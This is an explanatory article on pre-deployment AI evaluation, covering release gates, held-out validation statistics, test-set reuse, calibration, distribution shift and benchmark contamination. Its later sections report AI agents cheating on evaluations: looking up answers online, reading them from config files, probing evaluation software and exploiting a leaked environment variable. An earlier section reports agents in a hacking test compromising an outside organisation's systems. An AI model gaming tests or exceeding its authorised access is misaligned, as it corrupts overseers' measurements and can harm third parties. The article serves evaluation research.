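# Evaluating an AI model before deployment: validation, security testing, safety testing and the release decision

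## What the evaluation stage is and what it must decide

Model evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model to learn what it can do, how reliably it does it and what damage it might cause. In the evaluation stage, which follows all or part of training, a developer runs these tests so that someone can decide whether to put the model into use, for whom and on what conditions. The models range from small programs that score loan applications to the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

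Ordinary software is also tested before release, but a trained model needs testing for a further reason. The author of a payroll program writes the rules it follows, and a colleague can read them. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, numbers that training adjusts, example by example, until the outputs are close to the ones wanted. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist from engineers at Google, compares training to compilation, with the training data as part of the source code. By that analogy, the data needs testing just as code does, and the finished model needs what any shipped program needs, including a quick way to restore the previous version.

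### From data to release

A large general-purpose model goes through the longest version of the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides it into data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment and subsequent monitoring. The report does not list evaluation separately because testing happens during several of these stages. The diagram in *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research institute RAND, gives evaluation its own box, with arrows back to both kinds of training.

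Developers begin by gathering text, images, code and other material, then removing duplicates and some harmful or private content. They also keep two sets of data out of training. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set, which plays no part in that choice, to estimate how the chosen version will perform. One set cannot serve both purposes, because the version that scores best on it does so partly by chance, and its score will overstate how good it is.

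In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They save checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment of training, which they can test, compare or go back to. Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each model. The system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests and the reasoning about its release, bases the final judgement of dangerous abilities on the release candidates and the trend across training.

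A gate is a point that the model may not pass until it meets stated conditions or a named person or body approves. The largest developers now have several, and the earliest can come before pre-training. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits what people intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January.

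Post-training turns the raw pre-trained model into a usable one. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet the specification, so much of the evaluation is done before anyone discusses release. Developers can also decide during this stage whether training should continue. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the preparations for its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a two-week pause in certain training after AI agents taking one of the company's hacking tests had compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for their training environments, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

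The developer then builds the model into a system, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-5 inside ChatGPT along with web access, content filters and a chat window. At this point the developer adds many of the safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model: trained refusals, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, limits on access and action against accounts that break the rules. Developers layer them so that the failure of one does not expose everything, a strategy the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. It matters a great deal whether a test included these safeguards. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested how safely the model answers difficult requests with the system-level safeguards off, to see its underlying behaviour. Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview include safeguards unless the card states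 otherwise. Anyone comparing the two companies' percentages may therefore be comparing a model tested without system-level safeguards to one tested with them.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a gate that their strongest models must pass before internal deployment, and Anthropic has added a second, experimental gate after it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before applying it to research on making future models more capable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies have become more open about public releases, but far less is known about how they decide on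 internal ones, even though the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

Limited release, to chosen partners or testers, comes next, followed by general release. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model after release, but one that publishes the weights for download cannot do either to the copies other people hold. A mistaken decision to publish the weights is therefore the hardest to correct.

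A small model goes through fewer stages. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which compares traditional with generative AI, lists the traditional stages as data collection, the choice of input variables, training, deployment and upkeep, with no pre-training. A single automated gate may be enough for such a model. Breck and colleagues ask for a system that inspects every new model before it handles real traffic and must "either bless the model or veto it".

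### Three questions

Evaluators must answer three questions about a model of any size. The first, about performance, is whether the model does its job on data it has not seen. The second, about security, is whether an attacker could turn the model against its purpose or someone has already tampered with it. The third, about harm, is whether the model could do serious damage, either through misuse or through its own actions.

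How much each one matters depends on what the model can do. For a classifier that uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to predict whether they will repay a loan, performance matters most, and the main risk is that the average hides poor results for one group. Suppose the test set holds 9,000 applicants from one country and 1,000 from another, and the old model gets 4% wrong in each. The new model gets 2% wrong in the larger country and 12% in the smaller one. Overall error falls from 4% to 3%, but error in the smaller country triples. Breck and colleagues recommend release tests that set limits for each important slice of the data, such as an error below 5% and a change of less than 1% from the previous release. The new model would fail both tests on the smaller country's data.

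Security is a narrower concern for a classifier that scores applicants, but applicants do lie on forms, and an insider could alter the training records. The model outputs only a score, so nobody can get it to write a computer virus. It harms people by scoring them wrongly, or by marking them down because an input such as postcode acts as a proxy for their ethnic group. Carefully testing its performance on each subgroup therefore also covers much of the question of harm. The same is true of a medical classifier that looks for tumours in scans, except that its errors are more serious, and missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

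A general-purpose agent, a model that plans and uses tools such as a browser or a command line, does not fit this arrangement. It has no single job, so no single test set can establish how well it performs. Security becomes more demanding, because the agent reads web pages and emails written by strangers, which may contain hidden instructions meant for it, and because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without most of its safeguards. The kinds of harm also change. OpenAI's account of Astra distinguishes two pathways to serious cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions without a malicious user. OpenAI notes that the second pathway applies as much inside the company as outside it.

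Unlike the credit model, which is dangerous when it fails, an agent can be dangerous because it succeeds. An agent that gets better at finding flaws in software becomes more useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. A higher score can therefore be a reason to hold the agent back, whereas for the credit model it is simply a reason to release. Rules written for the credit model do not transfer easily to the agent. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI-specific risk-management standards predate general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems.

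### How the practice developed

Software engineers had long tested programs piece by piece (unit tests) and as a whole (integration tests) before a release. *The ML Test Score* carried those habits over to machine learning. It has 28 tests in four groups of seven, covering the data, the development of the model, the infrastructure around it and monitoring once it is live. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point for a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals:

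score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

A team that scores 6, 5, 5.5 and 1 in the four groups therefore gets an overall score of 1, which on the rubric's scale means possibly serious holes in reliability. The average would be nearly 4.4, which is in the range for strongly tested systems. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four groups important, but they concede that an engineer's work on an already strong group does not change the score.

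They then interviewed 36 teams at Google. No test was used by more than 80% of several dozen teams surveyed. They concluded that perhaps the most important test, checking that the model receives the same input values in live service as it did in training, was also among the least common. One team had a thousand lines of untested code producing its inputs. A speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because it only handled "vectors of numbers", until the interviewers asked how well it worked for African American Vernacular English.

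The rubric measures how a team tests its model, which is different from how good the model is, and it is almost entirely about performance. One of the 28 tests covers privacy controls on the data, but none covers deliberate misuse by users. Google's engineers had little reason to include such a test for the advertising systems they had in mind.

That gap began to close in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Such policies describe levels of dangerous ability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons or break into computers, and commit the developer to test for them and match them with safeguards. These policies have since changed. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to determine which safety level each model needed. The version it adopted in February 2026 keeps thresholds but puts more weight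 on an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic uses to decide about continued training as well as release.

### The possible outcomes

The outcomes are simplest for the small model. If the credit classifier passes, it goes live, preferably with a small fraction of traffic at first while the old version handles the rest (a canary release). If it fails, the old version stays in service and the team looks for the cause, which may be as ordinary as a late batch of training data. The team then retrains the model and tests it again.

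Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the natural remedy for a bad result is another round of post-training or a stronger safeguard rather than retraining from scratch. Under the risk-management standards that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the developer is expected to assess the risk, reduce it and reassess it until it is acceptable. If it stays unacceptable, the developer should add further measures, halt deployment or recall a model already on the market.

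What counts as failing depends on the developer's policy. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers, such as Meta, treat a threshold as the point at which to stop development or withhold the model. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, require stricter protections at each successive threshold, so a very dangerous model can still be released if its safeguards are strong enough. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level at which it had placed no earlier model, and it released Astra two days later. The weakness of this approach is that the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder to measure than whether a model can do a task.

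Developers now usually release models of this class with limits. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Evaluators of such a pair have to show that the model is safe enough with its safeguards, and they also need grounds for trusting the people who get it without them.

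A developer can also withhold a model from general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, only to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to a footnote in the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, so the company's most restrictive decision about a finished model up to that point came from judgement outside its formal thresholds. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company went further in November 2026 and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A developer's staff can still use a model that is withheld from the public, and Anthropic's had been working with an early version of Mythos Preview since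 24 February.

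## Validating a trained model on held-out data

Validation begins while the model is still training. At regular intervals, the developer runs the current weights on the validation set and records the average loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If a loan model gave a 90% probability to what actually happened with an applicant, the loss on that applicant is 0.11. At 10%, it is 2.30. Language models use the same formula, with the next piece of text as the correct answer. Loss can change when accuracy doesn't. If p rises from 55% to 95%, the model's answer is right both times, but the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.05.

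Early in training, the loss falls on both the training data and the validation data. Later, it may keep falling on the training data but rise on the validation data, because the model has started to fit quirks of individual training examples that do not recur in new ones. This is overfitting, and the simplest remedy is early stopping, which means ending training when the validation loss stops improving. Suppose the validation loss after each pass through the data is 0.41, 0.33, 0.29, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.33. A developer who waits three passes for an improvement stops after the seventh and keeps the checkpoint from the fourth. When pre-training a large language model, developers use most of the text only once or a few times, so the validation loss may never start rising, and they watch it mainly for faults such as a sudden jump. After post-training, loss is a poor measure of how useful the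 answers are, so developers choose checkpoints by their scores on tasks.

Each choice made using the validation data makes the validation score a little less trustworthy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists tuning settings, selecting input variables and checking a stopping condition among the ways that analysts reuse held-out data. If 20 checkpoints are all truly 90% accurate and each is scored on 1,000 validation examples, each score has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would average about 91.8%. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but choosing the best score always biases it upward.

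Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of this practice by training 36,000 models on five datasets. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings, then picked the best version once by its validation score and once by its test score. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with fewer than 2,800 examples. When they tuned every model on the test set, the winner did not change on any of the five datasets. When they tuned only one model that way and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models changed rank. A developer who compares a candidate tuned on the test set with an older model that was not therefore risks choosing the wrong one. The practice is common. The official example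 code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the same ImageNet images that researchers use to report results.

### Splitting the data

The simplest way to make the three sets is to shuffle all the examples and split them at random. This works when the examples are unrelated, which is less common than it sounds. A hospital's archive may hold six scans of one patient. If four land in the training set and two in the test set, the model can score well on those two by matching the patient's anatomy, which will not help with new patients. Assigning all of a patient's scans to the same set prevents this. The same applies to the messages from one user, the frames of one video and the questions about one document.

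The developer should split the data by whatever will be new when the model is deployed. A speech recogniser will be used by new speakers, so no speaker should appear in both the training and test sets. A tumour classifier sold to other hospitals will have to handle new scanners, staff and patients, so the test set should come entirely from hospitals that contributed no training data. Holding out whole sites usually gives a lower but more realistic score than a random split.

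When conditions change over time, the test examples should come from a later period than the training examples. A lender might train on loans from 2019 to 2022, validate on loans from 2023 and test on loans from 2024. A random split would let the model learn from loans made in the same month as the test loans, under the same interest rates and layoffs, but a lender has no such data when deciding on future applicants. If default means missing payments within a year, the lender must also wait until December 2025 for reliable labels on loans from December 2024. The inputs should include only information available at the time of the loan decision, which excludes an account balance recorded afterward.

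Preparation of the data can undo a careful split. If an engineer fills in missing incomes with the average of the whole dataset, or removes duplicates only after splitting, information about the test set gets into training. The split should come first, and the engineer should work out averages, scales and vocabularies on the training portion alone. (Test questions can also leak through the internet into the training text of large models, a different problem with different remedies.)

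### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the test set holds n examples, drawn independently from the cases the model will meet, and the model gets each one right or wrong. Call its true accuracy A and its accuracy on the test set Â. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two can differ by more than an error e:

P(|Â − A| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

To keep that probability below d, set the right-hand side equal to d and solve for n:

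n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of one percentage point (e = 0.01) and a 5% chance of failure (d = 0.05), this gives 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 examples. Halving the error quadruples the number. Reducing the chance of failure adds far fewer examples, because the number depends on d only through a logarithm. Cutting that chance from 5% to 0.01% raises the requirement only to about 49,500.

The inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is, so it requires many test examples. The scores of a model that is right about 95% of the time vary less from example to example than those of a model that is right half the time. At 95% accuracy, the usual normal approximation, with a standard error of √(A(1−A)/n), needs only about 1,800 examples for the same one-point margin. An evaluator who wants a guarantee uses the sample size from the inequality, and one who wants a reasonable estimate can use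 the sample size from the approximation. Neither accounts for wrong labels or for test examples that are unlike the real cases, and more data of the same kind fixes neither problem.

### Reusing the test set

The 18,400 examples are enough to test one model once. If a team fixes 32 models in advance and tests them all, any of the 32 scores could be misleading. By the union bound, the chance of at least one misleading score is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so the team can keep the total within d by allowing each model a chance of only d/32. This raises the requirement to about 35,800 examples.

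Real teams do not fix their models in advance. They submit a version, learn whether it passed and build the next one accordingly, so the test set has helped to shape the models it is supposed to judge. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, handle this by counting every model that could have arisen. The first version is fixed. The second can be one of two, depending on whether the first passed, the third one of four, and so on. Over 32 versions there are fewer than 2³² possibilities, about 4.3 billion. Dividing d by that number gives

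n = (ln(2/0.05) + 32 ln 2) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 129,000

Covering four billion possible models therefore requires only seven times as many examples as covering one. Using a fresh test set for each of the 32 versions would require more than 1.1 million examples.

For most teams 129,000 labels are still too many, and ease.ml/ci, a tool that tests each new version automatically, has two ways to reduce the number. One is to replace the test set whenever a version passes. While a set remains in use, every answer so far must have been "fail", so only one sequence of answers is possible and 35,800 examples are again enough. The other is to label only the examples on which the old and new models disagree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the example doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the models differ on at most 10% of cases, about 2,200 labels per version are enough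 to measure that difference to within one point with 99.99% reliability. Renggli and colleagues estimate that this would take one labelling team three hours.

Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment showing how much reusing held-out data can inflate a model's score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes, and set the labels by coin flip, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out data, even though the analyst had used that data only to check each attribute's correlation with the label.

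Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each query, it compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are within a threshold, 0.04 in the experiment, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of queries it can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the coin-flip experiment, it gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

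The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for machine-learning competitions, is simpler still. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of one point and a best error rate of 8%, a submission with 7.6% errors gets "8%" again, and one with 6.8% gets "7%", after rounding. Since the error rate cannot fall by a full point more than 100 times, the number of possible score histories stays manageable however many versions people submit. The worst-case error in the published scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the organiser publishes every score in full, it can grow with the square root. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that happen to get more than half the answers right, and takes a majority vote among them.

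Ordinary developers may not overfit this badly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had tuned against for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, with 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The better models lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This suggests that reuse of the old test sets did not cause the drop, because the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, would then have lost the most.

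Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had chosen images partly by how many paid workers agreed that the picture matched its label, and changing only that rule moved average accuracy by 14 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in the measurements of agreement had biased the selection. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained. Test-set reuse could account for some of that remainder, since a drop that affected all models equally would not change their ranking.

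These results are therefore more reassuring for ranking models than for certifying that one meets a fixed limit, and they come from contests over a single score. Developers of general models look at many scores at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the Ladder's protection weakens quickly as the number of criteria grows, because many more submissions can be "best" at something. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each, using feedback only on models that no earlier one beat on every task. On average, the attacker's model ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback covered only a single overall score. The attack was deliberate, and they did not determine how often the problem arises in normal development.

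AI agents that tune models can overfit to the validation data if they have access to it. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude search for better models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that got full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A team that uses agents for tuning therefore has good reason to keep the validation data out of their reach and tell them only whether each attempt beat the best so far.

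### Comparing a candidate with the model in use

Most release decisions are about replacing an existing model. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) points out that a simpler or cheaper model may be worth adopting even if it is not better, provided it is not meaningfully worse. To judge this, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The evaluator has to set this margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it is easy to find one that the candidate happens to meet.

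Take a credit model that costs half as much to run as the current one, and a margin of 0.5 points. On 10,000 test applicants the current model gets 9,600 right and the candidate 9,580, a difference of −0.2 points. The current model alone is right on 160 applicants, the candidate alone on 140, and on the other 9,700 they are both right or both wrong. Because both models scored the same people, the evaluator can work with the difference on each applicant:

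standard error = √((160 + 140)/10,000 − 0.002²) / √10,000 ≈ 0.17 points

The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is −0.2 − 1.645 × 0.173, or about −0.48 points. This is inside the margin, so the candidate narrowly passes. An evaluator who treated the two accuracies as independent measurements would get a standard error of 0.28 and a lower end of −0.66, and would reject the same candidate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra questions.

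A common mistake is to release a candidate model because a test found no significant difference between it and the current one. In the example, a fair coin would split the 300 disputed applicants at least as unevenly as 160 to 140 about 27% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. This is not evidence that the candidate is safe, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two models. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the candidate is truly worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the candidate unless the data prove harm would release it with probability 0.558. A rule that requires proof of non-inferiority would release it with probability 0.00083.

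Losses within the margin can also add up over successive releases. Ten models, each 0.4 points worse than the last, could all pass a test that allows a 0.5-point loss, for a total loss of four points, so it is wise to compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well. Rules that accept any measured improvement can also let performance decline between versions. *TAME* (2026) describes a system that kept revising the written instructions for a language model. With no margin, it accepted 12 edits per run, 45% of which brought no gain on the test set, and in 7 of 10 runs some version in use was clearly worse than an earlier one. Requiring an improvement of one standard error led to the same final gain with a third of the edits.

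All these calculations assume independent examples. Many language-model tests ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get all of its questions wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding, to the ordinary variance, the products of the deviations of every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

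Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counted in both orders. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they are always identical, each group counts as a single question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, which made the test about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. In the credit example, a standard error just 6% larger would have turned the pass into a fail, and an increase of that size could easily occur if some applicants appeared more than once.

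Evaluators can calculate in advance how small a difference a test can detect. By Miller's formula, a paired comparison needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, under plausible assumptions about how the scores vary. With 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers to each question lowers this to 7.5 points by averaging out the randomness in the model's answers, though the choice of questions still adds some randomness. Evaluators can also test in batches and stop once the result is clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that checking for a two-point improvement in this way used 63% of the usual number of examples.

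### Subgroups and calibration

Average performance can improve while performance for one group gets much worse, as with the credit model whose error tripled in the smaller country. Every group that matters therefore needs its own estimate, and the sample sizes above apply to each group separately. For a group of 400 people in the test set, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of nearly seven points either way. To measure 20 groups to within three points each, with a 5% chance that any of the 20 estimates is off by more, a developer needs about 3,700 examples per group. A random sample rarely has that many people from small groups, so the developer has to collect extra examples from those groups and then weight all groups by their real size when calculating the overall average.

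Testing many groups also raises the chance that one looks bad by luck. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence for each group. This makes release harder if the release rule requires proof of non-inferiority in every group. But as *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* warns, it makes release easier if the rule blocks release only when harm is proved. In that case, a developer who adds groups to be careful can end up with a weaker test.

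Accuracy also leaves out whether the model's probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A model is well calibrated if, among all the applicants to whom it gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% do default. To check this, the evaluator sorts the test cases into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with what happened. Suppose the results for 10,000 applicants are these:

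| Applicants | Average predicted default | Actual default |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 25% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.7 points. The model ranks the three bins correctly, so a measure based only on ranking would not reveal the error. But a lender who sets interest rates from these probabilities would charge most customers too little, because actual defaults in the largest bin are 50% higher than predicted. This is usually easy to fix. The developer fits a simple correction that maps the model's probabilities to observed frequencies, using validation data so that the test set stays untouched. The developer also needs to check calibration by group, because overestimates for one group can cancel underestimates for another.

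### When the users differ from the test data

Every guarantee so far depends on the test examples coming from the same population as the cases the model will handle. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or the relation between inputs and outcomes may change, as when a recession makes a once-safe income risky. Even if only the frequency of the outcome changes, a good test result can become misleading. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. On a test set where half the scans show tumours, 89% of its alarms are correct, but this falls to about 7% in a screening programme where 1% of scans show tumours.

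Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, built a model into its product to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. It was also poorly calibrated. Part of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis, but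 hospitals that relied on Epic's figure could still have expected too much of the model.

The best protection is a test on recent, labelled data from the place where the model will be used. A hospital can do this by running the model for a few months with its alerts hidden from staff, then comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients. Where labels are slow or expensive to get, *Suitability Filter* (2025) offers a statistical substitute. It estimates the probability that the classifier is right in each case, then tests whether the average probability on the users' data is lower than on the test data by more than a set margin. These estimates also rely on past data, so the filter can miss a shift that makes the classifier confidently wrong.

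## When test data has leaked or become too easy

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can raise a model's score without making the model better at the work the test is meant to represent. A hospital that trains a tumour classifier knows which scans it used and can keep the test scans separate. This is harder for a developer that trains a language model on much of the internet, because researchers publish test questions there for others to use, and people copy them into code repositories, forum threads and new datasets.

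*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test questions, reworded copies, and new questions from the same source as the test. Most developers keep their training data secret, but the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models, is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data. Olmo's developers had filtered out test questions, yet one reinforcement-learning dataset still contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The developers have since fixed this. Reworded copies were more widespread. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one in the training data, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The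 definition of a reworded copy is broad, however. It includes more general problems with the same solution, and some readers would consider training on those ordinary learning rather than contamination.

An agent can also find the answers during the test, even if they were not in its training data. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes cases from the logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking contests, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the answer online three times and its older model o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code in which someone had already fixed the bug. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software they needed. Turning it off would not have prevented every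 leak, because agents also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file. Successful cases were rare in those logs, which date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models had cheated in every one of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, some models probed the evaluation software for answers.

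A test can leak information through something as small as the name of a setting. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model has to work out which of five designed proteins bind to a target. Exactly one does, but the instructions don't give the number. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had inferred it from an environment variable, a setting that programs on the machine can read, because an identifier there included the phrase "single_true". With that information, a model can pick one protein at random and be right a fifth of the time. OpenAI was already preparing replacements, and the leak contributed to its decision to retire the test. The data had never been public, so a search of the training data would not have revealed the problem. There is no sign that the clue helped the finished GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

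### How much a leak adds to the score

A test question that appears in the training data may not have changed the model's score, because the model might have answered it correctly anyway. To measure the effect, a researcher needs to compare versions of the same model trained with and without that question.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) made this comparison with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each offered four answers, and choosing the right one required a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two add-on sets of weights, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the rest. Without the relevant fact, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points. Because the training repeated each fact many times and the facts were arbitrary, these figures show that exposure has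 an effect, but evaluators can't simply subtract them from another model's score.

Spiesberger and colleagues came closer to normal training conditions. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in Olmo's data were reworded test questions, and they fine-tuned models on data with that proportion of reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that the models had not seen in any form. In a related experiment with more copies, the gain did not extend to a test of similar puzzles, but Olmo scored close to chance on that test and might not have shown a gain anyway. They found no copies of MuSR in Olmo's real data, so the result is an estimate of what contamination at that rate would do. Because scores rose even on unseen questions, results may stay much too high if an evaluator deletes only the leaked ones.

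The effect of leaked test data also depends on how many copies the model was trained on. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for today's models.

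### Ways to detect contamination

The oldest method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. This can catch exact copies, but it misses most reworded ones. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the reworded copies they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces copies. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces copies and only 0.6% of the MBPP copies.

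Test makers can also put a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains it from their training data, and an evaluator can check whether a model can complete it. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the string, or if a developer doesn't filter for it.

Evaluators can also check for leaks by prompting a model to reproduce the test. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Such reproduction is strong evidence of a leak, but a model that cannot recite the test may still have benefited from seeing it.

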